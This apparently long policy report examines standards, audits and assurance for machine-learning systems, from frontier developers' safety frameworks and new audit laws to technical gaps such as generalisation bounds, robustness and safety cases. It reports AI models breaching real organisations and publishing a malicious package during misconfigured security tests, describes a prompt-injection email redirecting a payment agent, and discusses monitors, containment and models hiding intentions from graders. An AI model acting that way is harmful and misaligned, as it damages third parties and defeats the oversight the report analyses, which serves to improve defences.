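The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to a system based on its purpose, such as reading brain scans or screening job applicants. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no single purpose. Developers can turn one into a software agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and letting it carry out multi-step tasks. The sector standards fit such models badly. Developers' own policies, a European code of practice, voluntary American guidance and a few new audit laws fill part of the gap.

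### A component with no fixed job

A hypothetical accountancy firm connects a general-purpose model to its email and bank account so that the resulting agent can pay suppliers' invoices. Thousands of other customers use the same model for different work.

Engineers can't give a general-purpose model an integrity level under IEC 61508 or ISO 26262, because the harm it could do depends on the tools it is connected to. If a model used by an accountancy firm gives a wrong account number in a chat window, a person can check it before paying, but if the model controls the bank account, the same mistake can send £20,000 to a stranger. The developer doesn't know which tools customers will connect, and the firm can't see how the developer trained the model.

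The firm would also struggle to write an operational design domain for an agent that reads whatever people send. A fraudster could email an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a different account, and the agent might follow it. A low failure rate on 30,000 ordinary emails would not show how the agent handles emails designed to fool it.

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 200-step task without a mistake about 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰).

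A safety case concerns deployment "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). An accountancy firm that uses a general-purpose model has such a context but knows little about the model, while the developer knows the model but has no specific context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) focuses on the companies that train models and leaves out those that build products on them.

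Evidence about a model also goes out of date quickly. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. By comparison, the aviation committee has been working on ED-324 since 2019.

### Thresholds that developers set themselves

The largest developers publish frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release without stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates models, found that under three of these frameworks developers test for dangerous capabilities during training and before and after deployment. They also undertake to halt development or deployment if their safeguards can't manage the risk.

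OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the April 2025 version of the company's policy, which tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a system with a High capability, and a system with a Critical capability also needs them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was looking to revise the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Google DeepMind published the third version of its own framework in September 2025, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's took effect in February 2026.

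These thresholds can change what a company does. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra in August after finding that the model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. But the company also decides what "sufficiently" means, whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether to keep the rule. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the new version of Anthropic's framework dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, which compares the 2025 frameworks, reports that all three companies leave the hardest decisions to senior managers, boards or bodies attached to the company.

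OpenAI now wants some thresholds to apply across the industry. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports its proposal of 30 November that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building models beyond each agreed level of capability. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To measure capability, OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of a passage as it reads them in order, then

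perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A lower perplexity means better prediction, but different developers' values are hard to compare, partly because their software may cut text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose one model processes a passage as 100 pieces with a perplexity of 16, and another processes it as 200 pieces with a perplexity of 4. Both models gave the whole passage the same probability, since 16¹⁰⁰ equals 4²⁰⁰, even though the second model's perplexity is a quarter of the first's.

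InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that comparison is difficult and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

### The European code and American guidance

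A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". Signatories must assess risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They must also define measurable risk tiers and justify which levels of risk they consider acceptable. Providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but following it doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

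So the code requires developers to set thresholds but largely lets them choose the level. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) explaining how its practices match the code and California's law on frontier AI. The document says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. A regulator who follows the references from the code therefore ends up at thresholds that OpenAI set itself. OpenAI also cites ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the Commission found unsuitable for the Act's quality-management duty.

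In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in 2024. Both suggest what an organisation should consider but set no pass mark. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models. In January 2026 NIST released draft guidance on running automated benchmark tests of language models, and the next month CAISI began an initiative on standards for agents, covering their security and identity. Identity matters to the accountancy firm's bank because it needs to know whether a person or an agent ordered a payment, and on whose authority.

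A June 2026 executive order asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). This gives officials time to test the models, but the order does not define an acceptable result. Industry insiders doubt that CAISI has enough expertise and money to examine the newest models properly, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

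### What the new auditors would check

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, requires annual audits starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

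In financial auditing, auditing standards cover how auditors work, such as how they plan an audit and gather evidence. Auditors judge the accounts themselves against separate accounting standards. Frontier AI has no equivalent of those accounting standards, so its auditors need criteria from somewhere else.

Under SB 315, the audit criteria come mainly from the developer. Law firms describe the audit's scope differently, but DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on developers' frameworks. Akerman compares this to securities law, because the state makes companies disclose what they do but does not decide which models are good or bad. The auditor then checks whether companies do what they disclosed.

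Suppose one developer's framework allows release only if its agent obeys malicious emails in fewer than 1% of tests, and another's allows up to 10%. The first company would fail an audit against its own framework if it released an agent that obeyed 2% of them, while the second would pass with an agent that obeyed 8%. Such an audit would help catch a company that ignores its own policy, which Akerman says neither California nor New York has a clear way to do. But it also gives companies a reason to write policies that are easy to meet.

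The auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer still chooses whom to hire. There are roughly five frontier laboratories, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which criticises one developer's plan for private assessors. An audit firm that lost one of those laboratories as a client would lose about a fifth of its possible market. The institute suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent.

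California's AB 1405, which the governor signed later in 2026, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A violation could lead to removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General, according to a digest of the bill that CalMatters published before it became law. These rules cover auditors' conduct, so the test that a model must pass would have to come from whichever law calls for the audit. A companion law, SB 813, covers how outside organisations assess systems for compliance with state law. If the law being assessed is the state's requirement to publish and follow a safety framework, the developer again sets the criteria.

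President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement, on 29 September 2026. The companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The outside assessor is to judge whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an alarm designed to catch half of an agent's harmful actions would meet this criterion if it caught half.

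Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, but the companies agreed to meet to establish standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning a private body to write standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* says the body, called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. It could supply the missing criteria, but the companies being audited against them would have founded it.

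### When the test itself does the damage

Evaluators often test whether a model can break into computers by giving it practice targets on an isolated network. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations, dating back to April, had been misconfigured, and that three models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model) had breached three real organisations. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, which ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by late September, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

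The evaluations were meant to measure danger, but they also created it. Anthropic had no agreed standard for proving that a test network was closed before starting, or for deciding who should watch the run, when to stop it, and how soon to tell the organisations affected. Testing laboratories in many industries follow ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for competence, but it was not written for test items that can attack people outside the laboratory.

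OpenAI had a similar failure in July, when its agents attacked the open-source platform Hugging Face during a test. Such incidents also make test results less reliable. If a model reached the internet during a test of its unaided skill, it might have looked up the answers, and its score would not measure that skill.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the documentation would ideally be a full safety case, but calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

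The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical guidelines under three headings:

- **Alignment training** aims to make the model behave as its developers intend. Developers should clean the training tasks, penalise attempts to cheat, and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide bad intentions there.
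- **Containment** aims to keep the model inside its test environment. Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, using versions of the model from the training run, and store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring** should catch harmful actions while the run is under way, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically before it causes harm.

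Under the proposal, several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for instance to generate data for another model.

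This is much closer to an assurance case than the earlier frameworks, but an assessor would still need acceptance criteria. The guidelines call for monitoring with "high recall", which means catching most harmful actions. Suppose a 30-day run contains ten million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with 95% recall would miss five. If it also raised a false alarm on one harmless action in 1,000, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, or one every four minutes, and the person on call might stop reading them carefully. The developers would also have to measure recall by planting harmful actions and argue, as a side claim, that the planted actions resemble those a real model would take.

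The guidelines cover training but not deployment, so they would not help the accountancy firm directly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside release. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provide oversight. thezvi was unsure that the September plan would be enough but thought it "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

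### Standards now or later

People who want to wait before setting standards have good technical reasons. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* described the method as at an early stage and needing more research before best practice could be settled. Eighteen months later, Feakins and colleagues were still rethinking its foundations. Practice is changing quickly too. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. A standard published that spring might have accepted a good sandbox as sufficient, and companies would have held certificates for it while practice changed.

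Standards can also shut out competitors. Some people in the industry worry that the new standards authority would make it harder for developers of open-source models to take part. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

OpenAI argues for starting work on standards now. In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, it wrote that standards could provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and baselines for safeguards. It has a commercial interest in this, since common rules would stop rivals gaining ground when it pauses for safety. But delay would hurt everyone else too. The Illinois audits start in 2028 whether or not criteria exist, and a customer like the accountancy firm could easily take "passed an independent audit" to mean that the agent is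 safe with a bank account. As of September, there was still no consensus on basic standards for independent evaluation, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

The case for waiting is much stronger for thresholds than for rules on how tests are run. Nobody yet knows how often an agent can acceptably obey malicious emails, or whether today's tests measure this well. But evaluators already know enough to check that a test network is closed, record which version of the model they tested, keep logs that nobody can alter, and promptly warn the victims of an escape. An auditor in Illinois could check all of this in January 2028, even if the industry has not agreed on any thresholds by then.

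## Which technical questions do the current documents leave unanswered?

Judging whether a neural network performs well enough is harder for an auditor than checking that a test network was closed, which requires little knowledge of statistics. Even when a regulator and a developer agree on a performance threshold, they often have no agreed method for showing that the neural network meets it. The guidance for cars, aircraft and factory machines has the same gaps.

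### How much data is enough?

Suppose the landing aid misreads 0.1% of the million runway images used to train it. A pilot cares how often it will misread runways it has never seen. The difference between the two error rates is the generalisation gap. In objective LM-04 of its March 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning an upper limit on this gap. An unlucky set of training images can always mislead, so the limit comes with a probability:

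P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the developers would be 95% confident that the gap is below one percentage point. The objective does not specify ε or δ. A standard would have to set them or explain how to derive them from the hazard.

The classical bounds depend on how flexible the model is. Its VC dimension, *d*, is the largest number of examples that a model of that type could learn to label in every possible way. A very flexible model can fit even random labels, so a low training error proves little. One common form of the bound, for *N* training examples, is

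gap < √[(*d*(ln(2*N*/*d*) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / *N*].

For neural networks, *d* generally grows with the number of weights. If *d* and *N* are both one million, the limit is 130 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the developers would learn nothing from this limit. Lowering it to one point would take about 135 billion images. EASA's slightly different formula gives 83 points in the same case, and EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose for large networks.

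Newer bounds do better in some cases. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) reports that the PAC-Bayes method has produced informative bounds for fairly small image classifiers trained on plenty of data, and even for some language models. But these bounds normally apply to a network whose weights are drawn at random for each prediction, whereas an aircraft maker wants to certify one fixed network.

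EASA commissioned a two-year study, MLEAP, partly to find out what applicants could achieve. The researchers tried several bounds on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions. *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) found that the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones.

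In the meantime, EASA lets applicants use bounds based on a separate test set, which do not depend on the size of the network. Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest one. For *n* independent test samples,

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2*n*)). With 10,000 samples, ε is 0.0136, so the test estimates the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many samples, and estimating the rate to within one in 10,000 takes about 184 million.

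*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calculates the sample size from a chosen tolerance. For instance, if the landing aid is allowed to misread up to 2% of images and its designers aim for 1%, the margin is one percentage point and they need about 18,400 test images. This figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is cautious because it has to hold for any error rate. When errors are rare, the 3/*r* rule gives a tighter limit, but neither method comes close to showing a rate as low as one catastrophic error in a billion hours.

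Both calculations also assume that the samples are independent and match real operation. The effective sample size of 10,000 frames from 50 landings is much closer to 50 than to 10,000. On the second assumption, Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, but no method they tested could isolate even a few of them, and experts still had to interpret the results. A standard could set the confidence level and require developers to count landings instead of frames, but nobody yet has a reliable measurement to support the side claim that the landings are typical.

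### What counts as robust?

Small disturbances, such as electrical noise in the camera, should not change a network's output. Researchers usually express this as pointwise robustness. A classifier *f* is robust at an input *x*, within a distance η, if *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *y* no further than η from *x*. For the shuttle, *x* might be one image of a pedestrian, and the property holds if the detector still detects the pedestrian after any change to the image no larger than η.

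In notes dated December 2019, which became part of the TIGARS report, Bloomfield and colleagues objected that researchers choose η arbitrarily and that mathematical distance is a poor guide to what people see. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, one measure of distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness. Brightening every pixel by 0.02, which few people would notice, moves the image a distance of √(10,000 × 0.02²) = 2. Painting out a distant pedestrian who covers 16 pixels, by changing each one by 0.5, also moves it √(16 × 0.5²) = 2. If η is large enough to include the harmless change, it also includes the harmful one, and by that standard the detector should go on reporting a pedestrian who is no longer in the picture.

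They added that an attacker has easier options than altering pixels, such as covering a stop sign. Pointwise robustness could support a narrow safety claim about camera noise, which consists of small changes to pixels, although they could not think of any safety claim it would support. It can't support claims about fog or unusual clothing.

Even this limited property is hard to prove. Some tools turn every calculation in the network into constraints and search for an input that violates the property. They give exact answers, but the problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the known methods take exponentially longer as the network grows. The best-known success was with networks of 300 hidden units each, built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand units, though it is promoting a statistical alternative.

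Abstract interpretation handles larger networks by tracking ranges of values, but it loses some precision. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes max(0, *x* − 0.5), another computes max(0, 0.5 − *x*), and the network adds them. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.1, so a simple tool that adds the two ranges calculates a maximum of 0.2. The true maximum is 0.1, because the two units are never positive together. If the permitted maximum were 0.15, the network would be safe but the tool could not prove it. According to Galibert and colleagues, most checks of either kind cover only the neighbourhood of chosen inputs, and checking the whole input space is feasible only for networks with few inputs.

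The documents also define "robustness" differently. EASA uses "stability" for ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise, and "robustness" for adverse conditions, such as snow. ISO and IEC use "robustness" for both. A supplier's robustness report might therefore consist mostly of noise tests, which EASA would not count as evidence of robustness. A useful standard would specify the disturbances, their severity in physical units and how far the output may change. For the landing aid, "visibility down to 800 metres" would be more useful to an assessor than a distance in pixel values. Galibert and colleagues recommend combining statistical tests over many conditions with formal checks around selected inputs. This combination is probably the best evidence available.

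### What evidence survives an update?

After the shuttle's operator retrains the detector, the requirements and the ODD still apply, but the test results are for the previous network.

Bloomfield and colleagues trained a neural network to classify computer-network sessions as clean or attacks, then retrained it with twice as much data. On 170,603 test sessions, accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network got 784 sessions wrong that the original had got right. Based on the rounded accuracy figure, it made about 1,700 errors in total, so nearly half were new. An operator who had planned around the original network's weaknesses would not have been ready for the new errors.

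Some of the old evidence can carry over. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so

P(new wrong) ≤ P(old wrong) + P(disagree).

Engineers can count disagreements without labelling any data. If the shuttle's old detector missed one pedestrian in 10,000, and the two versions disagree in at most one encounter in 20,000, the new one misses no more than 1.5 in 10,000. This bound is useful for minor adjustments, but an update that improves performance substantially will usually need new tests. In the TIGARS experiment, the two versions disagreed on about 2.2% of sessions, so the bound would have guaranteed only an error rate below 4.5% for a network whose measured error rate was 1%.

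The documents are vague about whether developers can reuse test data after retraining a model. EASA warns that developers who change the training after seeing the test results may need a new, independent test set. If the TIGARS team had added the 784 sessions to the training data, the next score on the same test set would have overstated the network's performance. An operator that retrained the shuttle four times a year and studied every failure could need 30,000 new encounters each time. The FDA's change control plans fix the pass mark in advance but do not solve this problem. One reason for the vagueness may be that few developers would welcome a rule that made them discard expensive test data.

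Learning in operation is even harder to assure, because the weights could change between an inspection and the next flight. EASA requires applicants to confirm that their systems cannot learn in operation. A standard that allowed it would have to specify what may change, which tests new weights must pass before the system uses them, and when the system must revert to the old ones. With strict enough tests, learning in operation would become ordinary retraining done automatically.

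IEC 62853, a 2018 standard on "open systems dependability", covers how an organisation agrees on changes, responds to failures and accounts for them. The TIGARS report recommends it for autonomous systems but notes that its abstract requirements need practical examples. Following the standard could show that the shuttle's operator would respond well to a bad update, but the operator would still have to find out whether an update was bad.

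### Machine learning at the highest integrity levels

ED-324's first edition goes only up to Level C. A standard for Level A would have to specify what evidence would justify confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, since testing can't provide it.

Some functions are small enough for a computer to check at every point on a grid of inputs, such as collision avoidance networks that replace a table of precalculated advice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes comparing such a network with its table at every grid point and storing every deviation. Because this involves no sampling, the generalisation gap that LM-04 addresses is zero on those points. A table with five inputs of 20 values each has 3.2 million entries, which a computer can check quickly. But there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, far too many to check. The method also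 relies on the table being right, and does not by itself cover inputs between the grid points.

In *ML meets aerospace* (2024), Luettig, Akhiat and Daw reviewed 70 articles on AI in aerospace and found a cluster of computer vision applications that were both critical and complex. They also applied the European and American approaches to a system that automatically detects devices connected to an aircraft's computers. The system could control cabin lighting, at Level D, or emergency lighting, at Level A. They met key EASA objectives, but many others did not apply because EASA had written them for systems that people interact with. When they argued from the Overarching Properties, they found several defeaters in the machine learning. This is one case, assessed by the people who chose it, but it suggests that an argument can reveal weaknesses that a list of objectives does not.

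Another possibility is run-time assurance that relies mostly on the monitor. If the landing aid's network fails once in 10,000 landings and the target is one failure in a billion, the monitor can miss only one in 100,000 of the network's failures. The check against satellite navigation described earlier might achieve that. A pedestrian detector is harder to monitor, because a monitor that could reliably tell when the detector had missed someone would itself have to be an excellent pedestrian detector. Engineers therefore can't agree on one architecture for every Level A function.

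### Reinforcement learning

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA's 2025 rulemaking proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. Much of the guidance on data assumes a fixed set of examples, many of them labelled with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, however, the system usually trains in a simulator, and the reward partly specifies what it should do, as a requirement would.

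Suppose developers train a shuttle to pass parked vans by awarding one point for every metre of progress and deducting 1,000 points for a collision. Squeezing past a van gains five metres and adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. The expected gain is five points and the expected loss is one, so the shuttle learns to squeeze past, exactly as the reward specified. The developers would have to deduct more than 5,000 points to discourage the manoeuvre, and an assessor would need a way to judge whether the deduction was large enough.

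Engineers can test a new version of a pedestrian detector on recorded footage, but recorded traffic is less useful for testing a new driving policy because it shows how other people reacted to the old one. If the new policy makes the car pull out earlier, the cyclist behind may brake, and the rest of the recording no longer applies. Developers therefore need new trials or a trustworthy simulator for each version of the policy, but the TIGARS simulator could not repeat a test exactly.

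Reachability analysis helps somewhat. It starts from a range of speeds and positions and computes every state that the vehicle and its controller could reach at each later step. If none of those states is a collision, the controller is safe under the model's assumptions. However, the ranges grow with each step, and the analysis requires a model of how the cyclist may behave. A standard would need to cover the reward, the simulator and these assumptions together.

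### Showing that redundant components fail independently

Shared mistakes weaken redundancy in conventional software, as they did in the voting networks on the metal press. Bloomfield and colleagues summarise experiments in which adding a second, separately developed program typically cut the failure rate by a factor of ten or a hundred, usually much less than if the programs had failed independently. Separate teams tended to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

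Learned detectors can share failures in the same way. Suppose the shuttle has one detector using a camera and another using lidar, and brakes if either reports a person. In the 99% of encounters that are easy, each detector misses one person in 10,000. In the other 1%, perhaps in heavy rain at dusk, each misses one in ten. Overall, each detector misses about one person in 900. If the failures were independent, both would miss the same person about once in 830,000 encounters. The actual figure is about once in 10,000, even though nothing connects the two detectors except the weather:

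0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0001.

An ordinary test can easily disprove that detectors fail independently, but it can hardly establish that they do. In 10,000 mixed encounters, independent detectors would have only about a 1% chance of ever missing the same person, so a single joint miss is strong evidence that their failures are connected. A test with no joint misses supports only the conclusion that the joint miss rate is below three in 10,000, a limit about 250 times the rate expected under independence.

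Developers would learn more by testing the hard conditions separately. Ten thousand encounters in rain at dusk would produce about 100 joint misses, enough to measure the rate well. Developers could then weight that rate by how often those conditions occur. This depends on knowing which conditions are hard, and nobody can be sure of having found them all. Still, a standard could require joint failure rates for each known hard condition and state that using different teams or training data does not prove independence.

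The standard would also have to cover disagreements between detectors and updates to them. Two detectors that disagree can't be settled by majority vote, so the designers must decide which one to trust. On the TIGARS golf cart, the lidar's distance measurements took priority over the stereo camera's. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that retraining could make a camera network better on average but leave it unable to compensate for the lidar's failures. Testing the new network by itself would not reveal this.

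### Incident data, assessors and overlapping standards

Closing other gaps depends more on policy than on mathematics. The TIGARS report urged regulators to encourage manufacturers to share safety information. American crash reporting now provides some, and Luettig and colleagues cite 400 crashes involving partly automated vehicles in about a year from June 2021. But a crash count can't show whether a network failed to detect a pedestrian or detected one and braked too late. To help other developers, a report would have to include the software version, the conditions and what the network detected. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep those details private.

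The documents also leave open how to establish that an assessor is competent. MLEAP concludes that experts must interpret the tests of representativeness, so the judgement of a dataset depends on the expert's competence. A standard could require assessors to pass a practical examination, such as finding faults planted in a dataset. That would be a better sign of competence than a general requirement for expertise in AI.

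The TIGARS report also recommended in 2020 that standards bodies stop duplicating one another's work. Its main example was risk management, where three international committees had published or planned standards. One of the planned standards, on AI, has since appeared as ISO/IEC 23894, and the European committee JTC 21 is writing another for the AI Act. Coordination has gone better elsewhere: EUROCAE and SAE International are preparing a single text for aviation, and the new IEC 61508 refers to TS 22440 instead of adding its own detailed AI requirements. Some overlap is justified when a law defines risk in its own way, but a small company still has to work out which definition each document uses.

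Another recommendation was for an authoritative introduction for newcomers, particularly software companies with little experience of safety engineering. Some industries now have guides, such as ECSS (2024), which introduces space engineers to machine-learning techniques and ways to analyse their failures. TR 5469 applies across industries, but it is written for people who already know functional safety. A start-up building the campus shuttle would still have to piece together an introduction from several documents.

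Finally, the report recommended that committees prioritize problems specific to machine learning, including training data and systems that adapt, over new versions of general standards. ISO/PAS 8800 and the draft of ED-324 now cover training data in detail. Adaptation has received much less attention, and ED-324 and TR 5469 leave out learning in service.

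## How can standards support a claim about behaviour?

Suppose there were a standard on data quality for pedestrian detectors, and an assessor certified that the campus shuttle's developers had followed every clause. The operator wants to conclude that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000. The certificate doesn't cover how many pedestrians the detector misses, so the conclusion also depends on the premise that any detector built to this standard misses at most one in 10,000 on this campus.

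The safety case templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for British defence allow for such a premise. A team may replace the claim "this component has property P" with "this component meets requirements R" if a side claim justifies the replacement. The requirements must be clear enough to check, cover every relevant safety issue, and ensure the property. If R is the list of clauses in a standard, the standard's committee would need to have met all three conditions for a campus it did not know about. A single detector that complied with the standard but still missed one person in 1,000 would prove the premise false.

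Compliance might still support the weaker conclusion that a detector is more likely to be good. The measure of weight from *Assurance 2.0* can test this. If 90% of good detectors and 70% of poor ones would earn the certificate, the measure is (0.9 − 0.7)/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.13 on a scale where 0 is worthless and 1 is the maximum. The certificate could give more support to a narrower claim, that the test recordings include every kind of person and light on the developers' list. An assessor who counts the recordings might approve 90% of complete sets and only 5% of incomplete ones, which would raise the measure to 0.89.

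A certificate is strongest as evidence for what the assessor checked. This is a practical reading of the "indirect role" that Bloomfield and colleagues foresaw for standards in 2019. Compliance supports a low-level claim in the assurance case, and other evidence and reasoning must connect that claim to one about behaviour, such as how often the system misses pedestrians.

### Where a standard can enter the case

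A standard can help define the claim. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give the example of a driverless car that must identify pedestrians at a crossing, in their correct positions, from 50 metres away. The network draws boxes around people, so the engineers turn this into a requirement that no box be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person. A network that drew no boxes would meet that requirement, so they also need a limit on how many people it may miss. If a standard defined a "miss" and an "encounter", two suppliers' miss rates would at least measure the same thing.

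Hawkins and colleagues list three sources for the acceptance criterion: the performance of an existing system, existing standards, and the views of experts and other stakeholders. Most current documents leave the figures to the developer, so standards could at present do little more for a pedestrian detector than specify how to measure its performance.

Compliance is probably most useful for showing that evidence is trustworthy, because trustworthiness depends on how people worked. The defence templates separate the claim that a test report appears to show something from the claim that the report can be trusted. Good version records, competent testers and adequate security all support the second claim. That supporting evidence may itself need evidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues admit this could get "horribly recursive". If the test records comply with a recognised standard, the team can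 reasonably stop there.

The TIGARS team tried something similar with PAS 11281, a British code of practice on how security affects the safety of connected vehicles. In their 2019 article, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend mapping the code's clauses onto the claims in a CAE case, and considering partial compliance while a vehicle is still experimental. The mapping makes partial compliance easier to interpret because it shows which claims the clauses support. For example, the clauses on maintaining defences can support the claim that nobody has tampered with the shuttle's model weights.

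Standards could also supply parts of an assurance argument. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend developing reusable "theories" separately from any one assurance case so that others can review them. One such theory might describe everything that could make a test campaign unsound. A committee that published a theory like this with its standard would address Rushby's complaint that the reasoning behind standards usually goes unrecorded.

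Finally, a standard could make shared incident data comparable. Suppose one operator logs every person its detector failed to report, and another logs only those for whom an attendant had to brake. Even with identical detectors, the first might report 40 misses and the second two. If both used the same definition of a miss, each could use the other's incidents to look for weaknesses in its own assurance case.

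### The shuttle's case

The small case described earlier had one side claim and no support for it. A fuller version looks like this, with C for claims, SC for side claims and E for evidence:

```
C1  Within the ODD, the detector misses at most 1 in 10,000
    pedestrians who are within 10 metres (95% confidence)
 |
 +- Argument: a long enough run without a miss limits the miss rate
     |
     +- E1   Test report: 30,000 encounters, no misses
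     |
     +- SC1  The encounters represent the campus
     |    +- C2  The recordings cover every condition on the ODD list
     |    |       E2  Assessor's report on the data-quality clause
     |    +- C3  The ODD list is complete, with realistic proportions
     |            E3  Survey of campus traffic
     |
     +- SC2  The test report is trustworthy
          +- C4  The network tested is the one on the shuttle
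          |       E4  Configuration records
          +- C5  The labels on the recordings are correct
                  E5  Independent check of a sample
```

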